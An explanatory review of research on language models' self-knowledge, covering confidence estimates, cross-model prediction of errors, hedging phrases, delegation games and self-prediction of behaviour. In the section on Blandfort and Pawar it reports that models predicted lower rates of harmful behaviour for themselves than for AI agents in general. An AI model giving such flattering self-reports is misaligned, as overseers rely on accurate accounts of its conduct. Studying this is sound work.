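Each model's errors should be identified by marking its answers rather than by some other estimate of what it knows, because such estimates can disagree. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods of detecting gaps in a model's knowledge. One was to ask the model for a confidence score, and another was to add "none of the above" to the options and check whether the model chose it. On one set of everyday-reasoning questions, these two methods agreed only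 7% of the time about whether the model Mistral-7B knew the answer.

No published study appears to have run the cross-prediction test on lists like Mason's, but several have run it on simpler declarations.

### Predicting which questions a model will get right

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained language models to predict whether a named model would answer an exam question correctly. In one version, the predictor received only the question. The score is again the chance that the predictor ranks a question the model answered correctly above one it answered incorrectly, and guessing scores 0.5.

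| Predictor | Predicting Qwen2.5-72B | Predicting Llama3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.753 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.747 |

The formula gives a self-advantage of about 0.01, which could easily be chance. It was about −0.02 when the predictors also saw the answers. With the answers visible, Qwen predicted Llama's errors much better than Llama did (0.875 against 0.788), which Xiao and colleagues attribute to Qwen's greater knowledge of the correct answers.

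Training might have hidden some natural self-knowledge, so they also tested five smaller models without that training. These models scored 0.69 on average, both on their own answers and on one another's. Qwen3-8B was better than Mistral-7B at telling when Mistral's answers were wrong, scoring 0.844 to Mistral's 0.633.

These figures cover all the questions, including the many that every model gets right, and those easy questions could hide a small self-advantage. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) therefore concentrated on questions where two models differed. They recorded each model's internal state after it had read a question, rather than asking it for a prediction, and trained a simple classifier to predict from that state whether a given model would answer correctly.

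On the full question sets, a model's own state usually predicted its success no better than another model's state did. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions, so another model's state was a good substitute. On the factual questions where they differed, a model's own state was the better predictor for all three models on all three datasets. In mathematics, it had no advantage even where the models differed. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success on a factual question depends on what the model has memorised, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends mostly on the problem itself.

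Using a model's own state gave a small advantage on factual questions, closing about 5% of the gap between the best other model's score and a perfect one. For Gemma-2-9B on one set of trivia questions, the published figures imply a score of about 0.53 from its own state and 0.50 from another model's, which is no better than guessing.

The choice of questions may also exaggerate the advantage. If another model's state partly reflects whether that model knows the answer, it usually helps to predict Gemma's success, because the two models tend to succeed on the same questions. But it misleads on questions where only one of them succeeds, which lowers the other model's score. This can happen only if the other model's state reflects its own knowledge, so the objection affects the size of the effect more than its existence.

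The result suggests that models have a little self-specific information to declare about facts, but it doesn't show that they can put that information into words.

### What models learn when trained to judge themselves

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, studied the effects of training models to extract such information. They had ten open models estimate their accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic before answering. They defined accuracy on a question as the probability the model assigned to the correct option.

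Before training, the models' stated estimates barely correlated with their actual accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on new topics. Training does not account for the whole increase, because the researchers asked the models for a number before training but afterward used a trained formula to read the estimates from the models' internal states.

The trained estimates often followed something other than accuracy, which Yax and colleagues call output consistency:

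consistency = 1 − H / ln M

M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for them, −Σ p ln p. Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts all of it on one option. A model that gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three has a consistency of 0.88 and an accuracy of 0.01.

For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, the trained estimates correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). They were far too high for many questions on which the model reliably chose the same wrong answer. On arithmetic, they correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

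The difference seems to depend on how similar the test questions were to the training questions. The arithmetic questions were similar to one another, while the medical test covered specialities absent from training. When models trained on arithmetic judged themselves on science or medicine, their estimates followed consistency there too. Across all the datasets, the less a question resembled the training questions, the more closely estimates followed consistency.

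Yax and colleagues compare the accuracy signal to third-person knowledge, because the model has learned how well it does on certain topics from a record of its results, as an outside observer could. They compare the consistency signal to first-person knowledge, because the model is reading a property of its own state.

A declaration can be specific to a model without coming from introspection. "I often get long multiplications wrong" would be a useful self-report even if the model had learned it entirely from a table of its past results. The cross-prediction test checks whether a declaration is specific to the model. Testing whether the model has privileged access to the information requires a further control, in which another model sees the same record.

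It's also unclear how specific the consistency signal is to each model. Yax and colleagues trained each model only on its own accuracy, and a question that makes one model switch between two options may do the same to most models. A natural next step would be to test whether each model's estimates fit its own consistency better than they fit another model's.

The models were also small and answered without writing out any reasoning. But the finding suggests a limit on honest self-report that may apply more widely. A model that holds a false belief as firmly as its true ones may have no internal sign that the belief is false.

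### Do hedging phrases carry a model's confidence?

Most people see a model's uncertainty through phrases like "probably" and "I think", not specially trained estimates. A model might use these phrases differently from people and still be informative, as long as it always used a given phrase, such as "perhaps", at about the same level of confidence.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They told the models to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. To measure confidence in a sentence, they sampled further answers to the same question and had another language model check which ones contradicted it:

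confidence = 1 − (contradicting answers / all further answers)

They then averaged this over all the sentences containing a given hedge. If "I think" has a value of 0.7 for some model, an average of 70% of that model's further answers didn't contradict its "I think" sentences.

Within one dataset, these values predicted the confidence of new sentences with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. With values from a different dataset, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. So the same phrase can accompany quite different levels of confidence on different tasks.

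Even the low errors within a dataset are less impressive than they look. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest error, but the values of its hedges varied little, with a standard deviation of only about 8% of their average. Using one value for all of its hedges would therefore have predicted almost as well.

The ranking of hedges by confidence was less consistent between datasets after Liu and Cohan stopped counting the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases. For Qwen3-32B, the average correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash it fell from 0.86 to 0.39. Most other models also showed a notable drop, although the small Qwen3-1.7B did not.

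For most of these models, a reader can learn something from whether the model hedged at all, but little from its choice between "probably" and "possibly". The study didn't compare one model's hedges with another's confidence, so a model's hedging may reflect questions on which all models are inconsistent.

Terranova and colleagues found another sign that the confidence models express can differ from their internal confidence. Training models to follow instructions made their internal probabilities less well calibrated but consistently improved the calibration of their hedges and stated percentages. If expressed confidence were based only on the internal probabilities, we would expect both to get worse. The models seem to learn to express confidence at least partly as a separate skill.

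### Acting on confidence

A model may have usable information about its own knowledge but express it badly. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim research report posted on the forum LessWrong, avoids self-reports by having models play games.

In the Delegate Game, a model can answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate whose past results it has seen. The aim is for the two to get as many questions right as they can, so delegating helps only on questions the model would have got wrong. On GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, eight of eleven models beat the score they got by answering everything themselves. Only two did so on SimpleQA, which asks for short factual answers.

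Some models failed because they delegated too much or too little, which could hide real self-knowledge. The report therefore also calculates the correlation between whether a model chose to answer a question and whether it had got that question right in an earlier test. Most models had a significant positive correlation on every dataset, but the highest was 0.32. If a model got half the questions right and delegated half, a correlation of 0.32 would mean it delegated 66% of the questions it got wrong and 34% of those it got right.

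That is good evidence that models can act on something related to their own accuracy, but weaker evidence that they act on information specific to themselves. The analysis controls for some superficial features, such as question length, but a model that recognised generally hard questions would also do well. Adding other models' results on the same questions would help separate general difficulty from self-knowledge. The models tested are mostly from 2024 and 2025, and the newer ones did better, so current models may score higher.

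The Second Chance Game depends less on difficulty. The researchers show a model a question it has answered before, tell it that its answer was wrong, and ask for a different one. The model doesn't see its old answer, so to give a different one reliably it has to work out what it would have said. Several models changed their answers more often than after a neutral message saying their response had been lost. However, the report suggests that most of them may have used another strategy, such as answering more randomly.

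### Models describing their own behaviour

The cross-prediction test became prominent through a study of models' behaviour rather than their uncertainty. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about their own hypothetical output, such as what its second character would be. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than other models trained on the same facts could predict it, and the researchers concluded that the models had privileged access to their own behaviour.

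Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that in this comparison one model may predict another badly simply because the two differ in many ways. A stricter test is whether a model predicts itself better than it predicts a nearly identical model.

One study tested 21 open models, including copies of the same model that differed only in their random starting point. Each model judged which of two sentences was better English, or whether a sentence was acceptable, and its replies were compared with the probabilities that it and the other models gave to the sentences. The study left out sentence pairs on which almost all the models agreed. The more alike two models were, the better one's replies matched the other's probabilities, but a model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity would predict.

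This doesn't directly refute *Looking Inward*, because Song and colleagues gave their models no training in self-prediction. A later study, *Would this change your answer?* (2026), did train Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about their own behaviour, and also on claims about each other's. After training on the same claims, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

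Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran the broadest study, *Strangers to Themselves*, which used nine sets of behavioural tests on models from six companies. For example, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each exam subject when the user objected, then asked the model to predict those rates.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
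| The model on itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, given the same questions (averaged) | 0.35 |

The last row favours the other models, because averaging several predictions removes some of their random error. Blandfort and Pawar also report a fairer comparison, in which they checked each model's predictions about itself against every model's behaviour. The average correlation was 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models, a difference of only 0.02. The difference was no greater for larger models.

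Asking the models about themselves did not make their answers more accurate, but it did make them somewhat more flattering about harmful behaviour. The models predicted rates about 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

The models did have distinctive behaviour to report in some tests. In tests of whether AI agents follow company policies, Blandfort and Pawar estimate that up to 97% of the reliable variation between situations was particular to the model. For accuracy in different exam subjects, the figure was only about 4%, because models mostly do badly in the same subjects. A declaration like "I am weak at this subject" could therefore be true of the model that made it but about equally true of any other.

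### Building the report from repeated answers

A model can describe its own uncertainty without introspecting, by answering the same question many times and summarising the results. *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking for the main city of France. A faithful summary of one model's answers might be that the model is 75% sure of Paris but that Toulouse and Marseille are also possible.

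The SelfReflect score tests how well a summary captures the range of answers a model gives to a question. It takes a fresh answer from the model, hides one word, and has a second language model guess that word, once after seeing the summary and once after seeing 50 of the first model's actual answers. If the summary contains the same information as the answers, the second model's probabilities for the hidden word should match in both cases. The score averages the difference over many words, answers and questions. Good summaries scored better than ones with altered facts 99.8% of the time, and better than accurate ones that left out some possibilities 94.2% of the time.

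Even advanced reasoning models at the time struggled to write such a summary directly. Sampling answers and then summarising them worked much better. Kirchhof and colleagues take this as a sign that models can communicate their uncertainty faithfully if it is first laid out for them as text.

The same method could produce an honest self-report about the stars, for example that the model gives a different estimate of how many there are each time it is asked.

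The method takes a lot of compute because it needs dozens of answers to produce one caveat. It also fails in the same way as the consistency signal, because if a model gives the same wrong answer 50 times, a faithful summary of those answers will express no doubt.
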